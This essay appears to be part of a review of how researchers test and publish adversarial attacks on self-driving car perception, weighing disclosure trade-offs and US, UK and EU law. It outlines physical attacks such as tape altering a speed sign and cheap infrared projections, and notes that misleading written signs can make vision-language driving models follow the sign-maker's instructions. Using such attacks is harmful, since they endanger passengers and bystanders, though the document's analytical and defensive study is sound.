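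The review also warns against building a test system by connecting a few research models, because real driving software contains ordinary precautions that can stop an attack. For instance, one published attack makes a car predict that a parked vehicle is about to move. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo, the open driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, would make no prediction for a stationary vehicle, so the attack should fail there.

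But they also proposed 12 attacks that researchers had largely overlooked, and they tried three of them on recorded street data. In one trial, they delayed the lidar data by a second, and the combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They introduced the delay themselves and tested no car, so the trial showed a weakness only in a model. Many published attacks may therefore not work on robotaxis, while some that nobody has properly tried may work.

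The review excludes systems in which one large model handles most of the driving, and these may fail in new ways. Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to interpret the road and suggest what to do. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues showed that misleading written signs in the scene can make such models choose the wrong action. They tested models for driving and for drones, as well as a small robotic vehicle, but not a self-driving car in service. In one sense these models read the signs correctly, much as Waymo's cars recognize a cone correctly, but they mistakenly take instructions from whoever put the sign there. A company that gives such a model control of a car would need to test for this even if its stop-sign detector were perfect.

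### Tests on people

Some attacks are worn, so testing them requires people. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on hats, glasses, clothing and patches meant to defeat face recognition or the detection of people. It excluded work on objects such as stop signs. Six of the papers had one to ten participants each, and the number in the seventh was unknown. None discussed how the researchers had obtained consent or whether the tests had formal approval. Only one considered possible harm to participants, from infrared light shone at the face.

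Participants may all have consented even if a paper doesn't say so, and many of these researchers tested the attacks on themselves, friends or colleagues. This makes the missing paperwork less alarming, but it also makes the results less useful. A pattern on a shirt may stretch and fold differently on a larger person, which a test on one or two people cannot reveal. The T-shirt that Wang and colleagues later used in their driving simulation had been tried on five people.

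Albert and colleagues want more real-world testing with a wider range of people, and want journals and conferences to make authors state the limits of their trials prominently. Their reason is ethical, since too little testing can hurt people as well as too much. Activists had approached some of them about using such attacks in dangerous situations, and someone who relies on an adversarial shirt may be identified and arrested if it fails.

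Researchers could largely settle whether such a shirt also hides its wearer from cars, without endangering anyone, by putting it on dummies of different sizes and in different poses at a closed site.

### What the safer settings leave out

Safety precautions can change the result of a test. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour because the roof was safe at that speed, but a slower car has more time to detect the sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away, needs one second to do so, and retains every detection. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second. At 5 miles per hour the car covers the 30 metres in about 13 seconds, and by the formula above the attack succeeds about 24% of the time. At 30 miles per hour the car takes just over two seconds, and the attack succeeds about 79% of the time. The example exaggerates the difference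 if the outcomes in each second are not independent, but a low-speed test of a hiding attack probably makes the car look safer than it is.

Simulation can test attacks at any driving speed, but its results depend on assumptions. Wang and colleagues measured how often a detector missed each filmed sign, then had the simulator drop detections at random at the same rate. A tracker discards a sign only after the detector has missed it several frames in a row. On a real road, misses probably come in runs, because a pattern that works from one spot will usually work from a metre further on. Random dropping breaks up those runs, so the simulation may have underestimated how effective the attacks are.

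Testers can reduce these errors by using the settings together. A team can film real signs on a closed site, put the results into a simulator, and check that the simulated car behaves like the real one at speeds both can reach. If it does, the simulator is more credible at speeds too dangerous to try with a real car. Shen and colleagues designed their testing platform this way, mainly as a simulator but with real vehicles to check it. A longer closed site also helps, since a proving ground allows higher speeds than a car-park roof.

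| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or recorded data | Whether an error could pass through tracking and planning, at any speed and over thousands of runs | Whether real light, real sensors and a company's own software would behave the same way |
| Closed site | Whether a real object makes a real car brake, steer or miss something | Behaviour at high speed if the site is small, and in weather or surroundings that the site lacks |
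| Public road | How a car behaves in ordinary traffic, with its usual maps | What caused a particular reaction, unless the tester has the car's records |

Testing an attack on a public road adds less than one might expect. Companies need ordinary traffic to discover situations that nobody thought of. Researchers testing an attack only need to find out whether a particular object or light makes a particular car do something dangerous. They need the car, the attack and suitable conditions for this, but they don't need to involve the public.

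Researchers can also estimate the danger to the driver behind without a live experiment. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 20 metres before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, they will collide unless the gap between them is at least that long. To measure reactions, a team can put a trained, consenting driver in the second car and leave enough room to steer clear.

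Closed test sites often have no robotaxi. The company that operates the robotaxis can bring one, map the site and record everything the car's software does. Outside testers usually can't, so their strongest scientific reason for testing on public streets is that the robotaxis are there. But suppose an outside tester projects a pattern at a passing robotaxi and it brakes. The car may have braked for the pattern or for a cyclist the tester didn't notice, and the tester has no access to the car's records and little chance of repeating the run in the same light and traffic.

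## Whether publishing attacks helps defenders more than attackers

A test on a closed site endangers no bystander, but publishing the results might. An engineer may use them to repair the flaw, while someone else may try the attack on a busy road. On these grounds, publication is justified if the repairs it prompts prevent more harm than the attacks it enables cause. Nobody can measure either amount of harm exactly, but researchers can check many of the facts needed to estimate them.

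### What the comparison depends on

The benefit of publishing an attack depends on whether a fix exists, how many cars receive it and how soon. The harm depends on what attackers already know, whether they can use the publication, and whether they have an easier way to do the same damage.

Suppose the vulnerable cars will stay on the road for $Y$ years. Let $b$ be the yearly harm from attackers who would find the flaw by themselves, and $n$ the new yearly harm that publication adds while the cars remain vulnerable. If publication leads the maker to repair a share $s$ of the cars after $T$ years, the repair removes the equivalent of

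$$E = s\,(Y-T)$$

years of exposure for the whole fleet. Publication then prevents more harm than it causes if

$$b \cdot E \;>\; n \cdot (Y-E), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{E}{Y} > \frac{n}{b+n}.$$

In words, the share of the exposure that the repair removes must be larger than publication's share of the attacks.

The numbers in this example are invented. A flaw affects cars that have ten years left on the road. Attackers who find it on their own would injure four people a year, and publication would add one more. The maker repairs 90% of the cars one year after publication. The other rows each change one assumption.

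| Assumption changed | Injuries prevented by repairs | Injuries added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 1.9 |
| The repair takes six years, not one | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| The repair reaches 10% of the cars, not 90% | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Other attackers would injure 0.2 people a year, not four | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A slow repair weakens the case for publication here but doesn't reverse it. A repair that reaches less than about 22% of the fleet does reverse it. The last row is a problem for researchers who stress that nobody had thought of their attack before, because repairing a flaw prevents little harm if nobody else would have used it.

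The example also assumes that the company repairs nothing until somebody publishes. If a private report would have led to the same repair, the injuries prevented should not be counted as a benefit of publication. This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure. With the numbers in the first row, publishing only after the repair would add 0.9 injuries instead of 1.9, because nobody could use the paper in the first year and most cars would be safe afterwards. A fixed publication date also puts pressure on the company, as the *Wired* story about the Jeep probably did on Fiat Chrysler.

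### Software patches and master keys

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when published research helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that people who discuss the misuse of AI research have borrowed ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a patch and send it to everyone. They warn against assuming that the same holds for AI.

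Locks with master keys are one contrasting example. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method that let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The building's owner couldn't download a fix and had to buy new locks.

Publishing an attack helps only those attackers who are skilled enough to use it but would not have discovered it otherwise. Some locksmiths said they had known Blaze's trick for years, and any burglar who also knew it gained nothing from the paper.

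Like a fix for a software bug, a fix for a flaw in a perception model reaches cars through a software update. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet, or keep the cars off the road until it has a new model. This makes publishing attacks easier to defend for robotaxis than for driver assistance in privately owned cars, which may be too old to run the new software.

Flaws in a perception model are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer who finds a missing check can add it and show that the bug is gone, but an engineer who retrains a model to resist one pattern doesn't know whether a slightly different pattern will still fool it. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences, which suggests that it often will. Retraining can still help, as it did for the pedestrian detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested. The engineer may also be able to catch the model's error without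 changing the model, through an ordinary software change such as a rule that discards an 85 mph limit where the map lists 35.

Some weaknesses lie in the camera itself. The owner of an affected car, like the owner of a building with old locks, may have to replace the hardware to fix them.

### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee tested the repair premise on cars already in use. Its paper *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes stickers designed to fool a model that its researchers had built. The stickers also fooled the cameras in two 2016 Teslas, which were made by Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. The researchers then reduced the stickers to a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. The camera read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control.

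MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, but by McAfee's own account, the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The car also accelerated only if the driver had switched on cruise control in a particular way. Cruise control is a driver-assistance feature, and an attentive driver could override it.

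McAfee told Tesla about the flaw on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, and published on 19 February 2020. Both companies had more than four months' notice, longer than the 90 days McAfee had set. They were grateful for the research, but neither announced a plan to repair the cars already on the road. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review, and owners could not upgrade to a newer one.

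Apparently none of the affected cars were repaired, so publication could protect them only by warning their drivers. Any other benefit had to come from later cars. McAfee could not fool the latest Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle, but it described its testing as "very limited". Mobileye had already told McAfee that newer versions handled such cases. The flaw was therefore probably repairable, but this is poor evidence that the disclosure led to the repair, because Mobileye may have improved the camera before it heard from McAfee.

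Mobileye also disputed that there was much to repair. It said that the tape could fool human drivers too, that it had designed the system to assist a person, and that self-driving cars would also rely on other sources such as crowdsourced maps (quoted in Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration, which leaves open whether they read 35 or 85. Showing drivers a photograph of the sign for a second or two would have largely settled this. Even a driver who read 85 might doubt that limit on an ordinary street, and a car that accepts it lacks a check that its maker could add.

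In an experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, a projector on a drone displayed false road signs. A sign shown for a tenth of a second, too briefly for many people to notice, was enough to fool a driver assistance system. According to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*, Mobileye did not count this as "spoofing", a word it reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise.

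These definitions matter because a company is unlikely to repair something it doesn't regard as a flaw. They also matter for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Fiat Chrysler launched one in 2016, the year after the Jeep demonstration. Bug bounties developed around break-ins, where a researcher can show they have gained control of something they shouldn't have, but an attack with a strip of tape involves no break-in. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that this makes such attacks dangerous, because "you just have to access the world that we're in".

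A researcher who hopes for a reward should check whether a company's rules cover attacks that use objects or light outside the car. If a company pays for reports of stolen passwords but not of patterns that make its cars brake on an empty road, researchers have less reason to report such patterns privately. If it also dismisses those reports, they have little reason to delay publication.

### Light that only the camera sees

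Mobileye's definition seems to include attacks that people cannot see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected patterns onto traffic signs in infrared light, which is invisible to people but not to many car cameras. In video filmed from a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres per hour, the attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on which error the team was trying to cause. The team used its own cameras and publicly available models, so the result doesn't show how often a carmaker's system would fail.

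Each repair the team considered has drawbacks. A filter over the camera's sensor would block the infrared light, but the camera would then perform worse at night and have more trouble finding lane markings. Fitting filters to existing cars would be expensive, since Tesla alone sold more than 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. Covering the signs with a film that absorbs infrared made them harder for a camera to recognise in ordinary light.

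Zimmer and colleagues proposed a software defence that counts the separate shapes in the picture of a sign and treats the sign as altered if there are too many. With a stationary camera, this cut the attack's success rate to about 2%. From a moving vehicle, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. By comparison, two common defences had left its success rate above 60% in a test on image files. The team seems to have set the detector's threshold using the same pictures on which it reported these results, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. An attacker who knew about the detector could also look for a pattern with fewer shapes.

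Checking signs against a map might not solve the problem either. Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps can be missing or out of date, and they expect a car will probably brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80 km/h. A fix that stops a car from speeding could therefore expose the driver behind it to sudden braking.

The team disclosed the attack and the proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and the camera-sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. The paper reports no reply and no repair, though the companies may have repaired the flaw without announcing it. Still, researchers who justify publication by the repairs it prompts need some evidence of repairs, and the tape and infrared attacks provide very little. The Jeep recall was a success, but it concerned an ordinary software flaw, and the mobile network could block the attackers' route overnight, which nobody can do for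 attacks made from the roadside.

The infrared study also shows that a new attack can help attackers even when its principle is old, because a lower price can increase the number of people able to carry it out. Earlier researchers had already fooled cameras with infrared light, but a precise projector cost tens of thousands of dollars. Laser equipment cost thousands and couldn't produce an error of the attacker's choice. Zimmer and colleagues needed less than $50 of equipment, and they published their code.

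### What attackers gain

Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, told Beene in 2020 that real attacks of this kind were "quite improbable" until truly autonomous vehicles arrived. Robotaxis are now such vehicles, but they generally have maps and additional sensors, so a trick's success against a 2016 driver assistance camera is little evidence that it would work on them.

People who only want to stop a robotaxi or make cars miss a stop sign have simpler methods, so publishing an adversarial attack barely helps them. It is more useful to an attacker who wants the interference to go unnoticed. There may be very few such people, but each could do serious harm. The attack is a poor way to target one victim because it affects any vulnerable car that passes, but this still leaves bystanders at risk.

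A lack of reported attacks would be limited reassurance, because investigators might not think to check the sign, and projected light leaves no trace on it. Publishing an attack can help even if no fix exists, because investigators and companies learn what to look for. A robotaxi company could search its records for places where several cars misread the same sign, or where a camera's reading conflicts with the map.

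The tape also shows that a publication can help attackers without including any software. The McAfee team needed technical skill to find the weakness, but anybody who saw a photograph of the altered sign could copy it, so withholding the team's code would have made little difference. The team could have made the attack harder to copy by withholding the photograph, but that would also have made it harder for other carmakers to test.

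### Whether to release the code

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) released the complete code for an attack and gave their reasons. They studied a model that uses a car's cameras to map lanes and road edges. Their software searches for natural-looking changes, such as shadows or wet patches, that make the model miss a real edge or detect a false one. On recorded street scenes, it suppressed 57.7% of the road edges the model would otherwise have detected. The false edges made a simple planning program stop unnecessarily in 33% of cases.

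One reason given for publishing is that such failures already happen without an attacker. The model missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5% of unaltered test scenes. Most of these errors were minor, but in one group of scenes picked for especially bad errors, the planner left the road 28% of the time. This is a good reason to tell people about the weakness, but it is weak evidence that the code gives attackers little help, because an attacker can choose the junction where a car fails, whereas natural failures occur wherever the light is bad.

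The team's better argument is that defenders need the tool. A developer can run it on a new model before release, find the scenes that cause errors, and train on them. But the team had no working defence to release with it. The team tried three standard defences, which recovered only 19% to 36% of the suppressed detections, and could only suggest others, such as checking whether a shadow fits the position of the sun.

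Wang, Song and colleagues say they had no single company to notify because they attacked an academic model that anybody can download. Yet they defend their assumption that the attacker has full access to the model partly by arguing that commercial systems increasingly build on published designs. If that is right, companies that use such designs should have heard about the attack before it was published. Zimmer and colleagues had not tested any company's product either, but they contacted five companies.

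The team judges that publishing helps attackers only marginally compared with the long-term benefit to defenders, but it doesn't estimate either effect. Its road test complicates that judgement. On a closed university road, two members copied the patterns roughly in chalk, and the model made errors of the kind the software had predicted. This makes the weakness more relevant to carmakers, but it also suggests that an attacker wouldn't need special equipment. Evidence that an attack works outside the laboratory is usually useful to both defenders and attackers in this way.

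Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, were more cautious. They studied cars that share sensor data, and showed that a dishonest participant could make a nearby vehicle seem to drift into another car's lane. In simulation, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. They acknowledged that releasing attack code could help both attackers and defenders. They presented the attack with a defence that detected 58% to 99% of attacks, and promised to work with the maintainers of the affected open-source software before any public release.

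They also published before connected self-driving cars were in large-scale use, so designers can change the system before there is a fleet to repair. In the comparison, $s$ can therefore be high and $T$ close to zero. The attacker has to be a registered member of the network, which excludes most vandals. They admit that the defence does not fully solve the problem, but the case for publishing is still much stronger than it is for an attack on old cars that nobody will update.

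Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication is also a matter of degree. A researcher can announce that a flaw exists, describe how the attack works, or release software that carries it out. In their review, Zhang, Luo and colleagues give only an outline of most of the overlooked attacks. Carmakers can use the outline to decide what to check, while an attacker would still have to do most of the work, although a skilled enough attacker may need only the idea.

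Withholding details also has drawbacks. Other researchers can't easily check a result without the code, and such checks matter because past defences have turned out to be weak. The team that drove four cars around a car-park roof did not say which one had missed the altered stop signs. This kept the most useful fact in the study from the car's owners as well as from attackers.

Keeping code private may also protect less than it used to, since AI agents can increasingly rebuild software from a written description. A researcher who wants to keep an attack from novices may have to leave out part of the method as well. Sharing the full details only with carmakers and trusted researchers is a possible compromise, but somebody has to decide whom to trust, and a company that does not intend to repair its cars may prefer to keep them private.

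## What the law permits and requires

Researchers who test a car or publish an attack also have to consider whether somebody could sue or prosecute them. Legislators wrote anti-hacking laws for people who break into computers, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the car's software. The camera takes an accurate picture of the sign, the software runs as usual, and the model makes a mistake. Laws about road signs and dangerous conduct fit this case much better, and they protect bystanders more directly.

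### Are stickers code?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from 1984 and allows both prosecutions and lawsuits by victims. Its access offence is entering a computer without authorization, or exceeding one's authorization, and obtaining information. Its damage offence is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Courts treat practically anything connected to the internet as a computer, so the act covers robotaxis.

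Putting a sticker on a stop sign doesn't give anyone access to a car's computer, so the legal argument concerns the damage offence. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) thought a prosecutor could argue that the stickers transmit code that damages the car. They made the same argument about a cheque altered so that a bank's software reads a larger sum, because the software turns the image into code. They offered this as a possible reading of the law and doubted that courts would apply it consistently.

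Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They considered a customer of an online image-recognition service who submits a doctored picture. The customer bypasses no technical barrier, and the service gives a wrong answer without losing data or becoming less usable. They therefore thought neither offence was likely to apply.

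A car on the road is a harder case than an online service. The law defines damage to include making a computer system or its data less trustworthy or less available to its users. Prosecutors have used the damage offence against people who flood a system with traffic until it stops working. A pattern that leaves a robotaxi stuck in front of an imaginary obstacle has a somewhat similar effect, and one that causes a crash may destroy the car's computer. The 2020 conclusion is persuasive for a sticker that only produces a wrong label, but less so for an attack that disables a car.

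Three of the researchers behind the famous stop-sign stickers also co-wrote *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), which warns of a growing gap between anti-hacking law and technical practice. In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) quoted, the paper compares a company founder who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who wears make-up to fool a shop's face-recognition system. Both have arguably transmitted information to trick a machine, although the shoplifter has every right to wear make-up. A court that treated stickers as hacking would struggle to explain why make-up, or a protester's patterned sweatshirt, is different, which is a good reason to deal with altered signs under some other law.

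### Van Buren and good-faith research

The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. Although his reason was improper, the Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted such a ruling and expected it to make researchers less afraid to test machine-learning systems.

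The Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can. It also described the damage that the law covers as technological harm, such as the corruption of files. The Court did not need that description to decide the case, but it makes a misread sign harder to count as damage. A passenger who tries a printed pattern on a robotaxi is therefore unlikely to be guilty of hacking just because the company's terms of service forbid it, though the company could still sue for breach of contract.

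In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline hacking cases where the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* quotes the policy in its 2023 discussion of the hacking law. Such research must be designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and its results must be used mainly to make the kind of product tested safer or more secure. A team working on a closed site can easily meet this standard, but one that makes a robotaxi brake hard in traffic does not, however good its motives. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

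Copyright law affects researchers earlier, while they are designing an attack. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted software, including a car's. A sticker doesn't bypass a lock, but a researcher designing one for a particular car may first want to extract the car's perception model. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and one for good-faith security research has covered vehicles since 2016. The latest renewal, in October 2024, lasts until October 2027.

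To use the exemption, researchers must have acquired the car lawfully or have permission from its owner or operator, and must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. The exemption protects them only from this part of copyright law. It helps someone who buys a car with driver assistance, but gives an outsider no right to open up a company's robotaxi. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) concludes that hacking law, copyright law and terms of service still create risks for researchers, though these risks are now better understood and in some respects much smaller.

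### Road signs and reckless conduct

California's Vehicle Code forbids anyone without lawful authority to attach any material to an official traffic sign, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that a sticker is computer code. The law sets heavier penalties for wilful violations that injure or kill someone. It also forbids unofficial signs, in view of a highway, that imitate official ones or are meant to direct traffic. This probably covers a projected speed limit. It applies less clearly to projected stripes that make a camera misjudge distance, since they don't resemble a sign or give drivers directions.

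Some states have a general offence that could cover conduct that more specific laws miss. In Colorado, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious bodily injury to someone else. The offence requires no injury or property damage, so trapping a robotaxi could be a crime even if, as the Denver prosecutor said early on, there was no damage. A prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was substantial, which is easier if the car stops suddenly on a fast road than if it stops at walking pace.

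In England and Wales, the offence in section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* closely fits altering road signs. It is a crime to intentionally put anything on or over a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Traffic equipment includes road signs, and the interference can be indirect. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Lawful authority or reasonable cause is a defence. A researcher might claim that safety testing is a reasonable cause, but would have trouble explaining why the test had to take place around people who didn't know about it.

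The law takes account of anything the accused is shown to have known, even if an adversarial sticker may look harmless to a reasonable person. A teenager who puts one on a stop sign as a joke, without covering the word, may commit no offence under this section. A researcher who puts up the same sticker, knowing that it makes cars miss the sign, is easier to convict because of the expertise that makes the test valuable.

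A tester who alters a road sign can break the law even if nobody is hurt and every passing car handles the sign safely. In 2006 the High Court considered a sign that had ended up on a carriageway, near where a car then hit a tree. According to the judgment in The National Archives' *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, the prosecution did not have to prove that the sign had helped cause the crash. The test was whether a reasonable bystander, motorist or not, would have seen an obvious danger, as LCCSA's *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (2006) summarises it.

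Irish law depends more on the defendant's own state of mind than English law does. Its offence of endangering traffic, reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Non-Fatal Offences Against the Person Act 1997* (1997), covers people who interfere with traffic signals and equipment or throw things at vehicles, if they are aware that they may injure someone or damage property, or are reckless about it. The English and Irish tests will usually give the same result for an expert who designed the attack. They may differ for a prankster who never thought about what might happen, because an English court could convict on the basis that the danger was obvious to others.

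### What the Automated Vehicles Act added

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reviewed the law on self-driving cars before robotaxis reached Britain. In January 2022 they concluded that most conceivable ways of interfering with such cars were already crimes, including hacking or obstructing them and spray-painting their sensors. They recommended only small changes, and Parliament made the main ones in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

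It was already an offence to tamper with a vehicle's "brake or other part of its mechanism", but it was unclear whether that included sensors and software. Since a provision came into force on 1 January 2026, the mechanism has included the equipment and software that let a vehicle drive itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Someone who paints over a robotaxi's lidar could therefore be guilty of tampering, but altering a road sign doesn't interfere with the vehicle's mechanism.

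The other change is a new offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It applies when somebody breaks section 22A and thereby makes an authorised self-driving vehicle commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures another person. The offence had not come into force by late 2026. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Until then, a tester who kills someone could face a manslaughter charge, though the commissions noted that lawyers have criticised using manslaughter in such cases.

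The new offence may not protect drivers following a self-driving car very well. A traffic infraction is, roughly, something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. A robotaxi that drives through a stop sign because of a sticker clearly commits one. A robotaxi that brakes hard for a projected obstacle may not, because a human driver who brakes for an apparent obstacle does not normally break the law. If the car behind then crashes into the robotaxi, the tester might escape the 14-year offence and face only the seven-year one.

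### Reform of the Computer Misuse Act

Britain's hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, has the stated purpose of protecting computer material from "unauthorised access or modification", but one of its offences covers any unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. A court might stretch this to cover displaying a pattern to a car's camera. A more serious offence covers people who intentionally or recklessly create a significant risk of serious damage. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if they risk killing or injuring someone, and 14 years if they risk only disrupting transport. The Act has no general defence for security research.

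The UK government announced a reform of cybercrime law in May 2026, but it would do little for people who test cars. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing sources who had seen the proposals, that the new defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm it was real. The defence would be open only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold. It would not cover putting a sticker on a sign or shining a projector at a car, since neither is scanning.

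The government expects to make the change through a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. It had not published the bill by early December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Meanwhile, researchers depend on prosecutors' judgement. One told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry about having accessed a criminal's network, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The American policy at least sets out in writing what researchers have to do to qualify.

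### Must carmakers attack their own cars?

A company that never tests its cars against attacks may also have legal problems. The main binding rule is UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which took effect in 2021 and has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. To get a type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must assess the risks of attack, protect the vehicle against them, and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections. The approval authority then tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high.

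The regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, most of which involve networks, servers and software updates. The closest to an attack on perception is manipulating the information a sensor collects, and the example given is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. That should include altered signs and projected patterns, since researchers have demonstrated both many times. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A company could argue that tape on a sign threatens no component, much as Mobileye argued that the tape's effect was not a flaw in its camera. A company that accepts the risk as relevant but rates it as low may also do little testing.

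ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, explains this work in more detail. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, estimate how serious the damage would be and how feasible the attack is, and decide what to do about it. The standard includes penetration testing among its suggested methods but leaves engineers to decide what to attack. It is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with Regulation 155.

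Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to have measures against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make a model err. However, Article 2 exempts AI in vehicles covered by EU approval rules from most of the Act, including Article 15. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for those vehicles, so carmakers may eventually have to meet a similar requirement under vehicle law. Even where Article 15 applies, it doesn't require testing with any particular attack.

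American guidance is more specific still. In 2022 NHTSA advised manufacturers to consider sensor manipulation, including altered road signs, blinded cameras and false detections by machine-learning models. But this advice is voluntary, and the United States does not apply Regulation 155. None of these four documents legally requires carmakers to attack a car's perception system specifically.

A carmaker could lose a lawsuit for failing to test its cars against adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed in 2018 that courts had no industry standard for judging whether a company had been careless about such attacks. Courts can now compare a company's procedures with ISO/SAE 21434, though it sets no minimum score against stickers or projected light. Calo and colleagues argued that a company that fails to anticipate tricks is as irresponsible as one with poor security. That judgment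 is harsh if nobody had thought of the attack, but reasonable for tape on a speed limit sign, which researchers publicised in 2020.

Punishing companies for hiding safety information can discourage testing if they have no duty to test. The law commissions recommended penalties for companies that hide such information from the regulator, with heavier ones if the hidden problem later kills or seriously injures someone. In their example, a company suppresses two tests in which its sensors performed badly at night, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, and its vehicle then hits a tree in the dark, killing the occupants. The company should be liable for the more serious offence because the hidden tests concerned the same type of danger. The Automated Vehicles Act contains offences of this kind. A company might be guilty of one if it found that projected stripes made its cars brake and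 left this out of its safety case. But a company that never tried the stripes would have no result to hide, so its lawyers might prefer that it not test them. A specific duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing.

### Where law and morality disagree

Suppose an American researcher discovers that a simple printed pattern makes a popular driver assistance system brake hard on motorways. She posts the pattern online with instructions and doesn't tell the manufacturer. She designed it on an open-source model and tested it on her own car on private land, so she hasn't broken into a computer, bypassed a lock or tampered with a road sign. Publishing it is probably lawful, since American law protects most speech about dangerous subjects unless the speaker intends to help someone commit a crime. But anyone can now use the pattern against drivers until the manufacturer fixes the system.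 A ban on such publications would also block useful warnings, which is a good reason not to impose one, but her legal right to publish doesn't show that she acted well.

Suppose a Californian team wants to test whether its car can read a stop sign with a patch on it. At four in the morning, the team goes to a dead-end street, fixes a removable patch to the city's sign, and drives towards it at walking pace with an alert driver. A colleague stands beside the sign to pull off the patch if anyone approaches. After ten minutes, they remove the patch and leave. The test poses almost no danger, but the team has violated the Vehicle Code, which forbids attaching material to an official sign without authority. In England, section 22A probably wouldn't apply because there was no obvious danger, though the team might have committed a minor offence by fixing a mark to a structure on the highway.

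The Californian rule is sensible even though it covers this team. A city can't check how careful each person with a sticker is, and drivers need to be able to trust every sign. The team could also have avoided the problem by asking the city for permission, or by using its own sign in a private car park, out of sight of the road.

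## Conditions that separate a legitimate test from harm

The Californian team on the dead-end street broke the law but endangered almost nobody, while the researcher who posted her pattern online probably broke no law but gave strangers a way to cause crashes on motorways. Moral conditions should distinguish these cases, and the three positions on attacking self-driving cars together supply eight conditions. In the table, these positions are called "defence" (defence requires attack), "consent" (no one may be put at risk without agreeing) and "resistance" (fooling machines can be a legitimate protest).

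| Condition | Who has most reason to insist on it | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is worth answering | Defence: a test that finds nothing useful prevents no harm | Only if the test puts someone at risk; a greater risk needs a better question |
| No safer method would answer it | Consent and defence: the extra risk buys nothing | Yes for risks to bystanders; for risks to volunteers, cost matters too |
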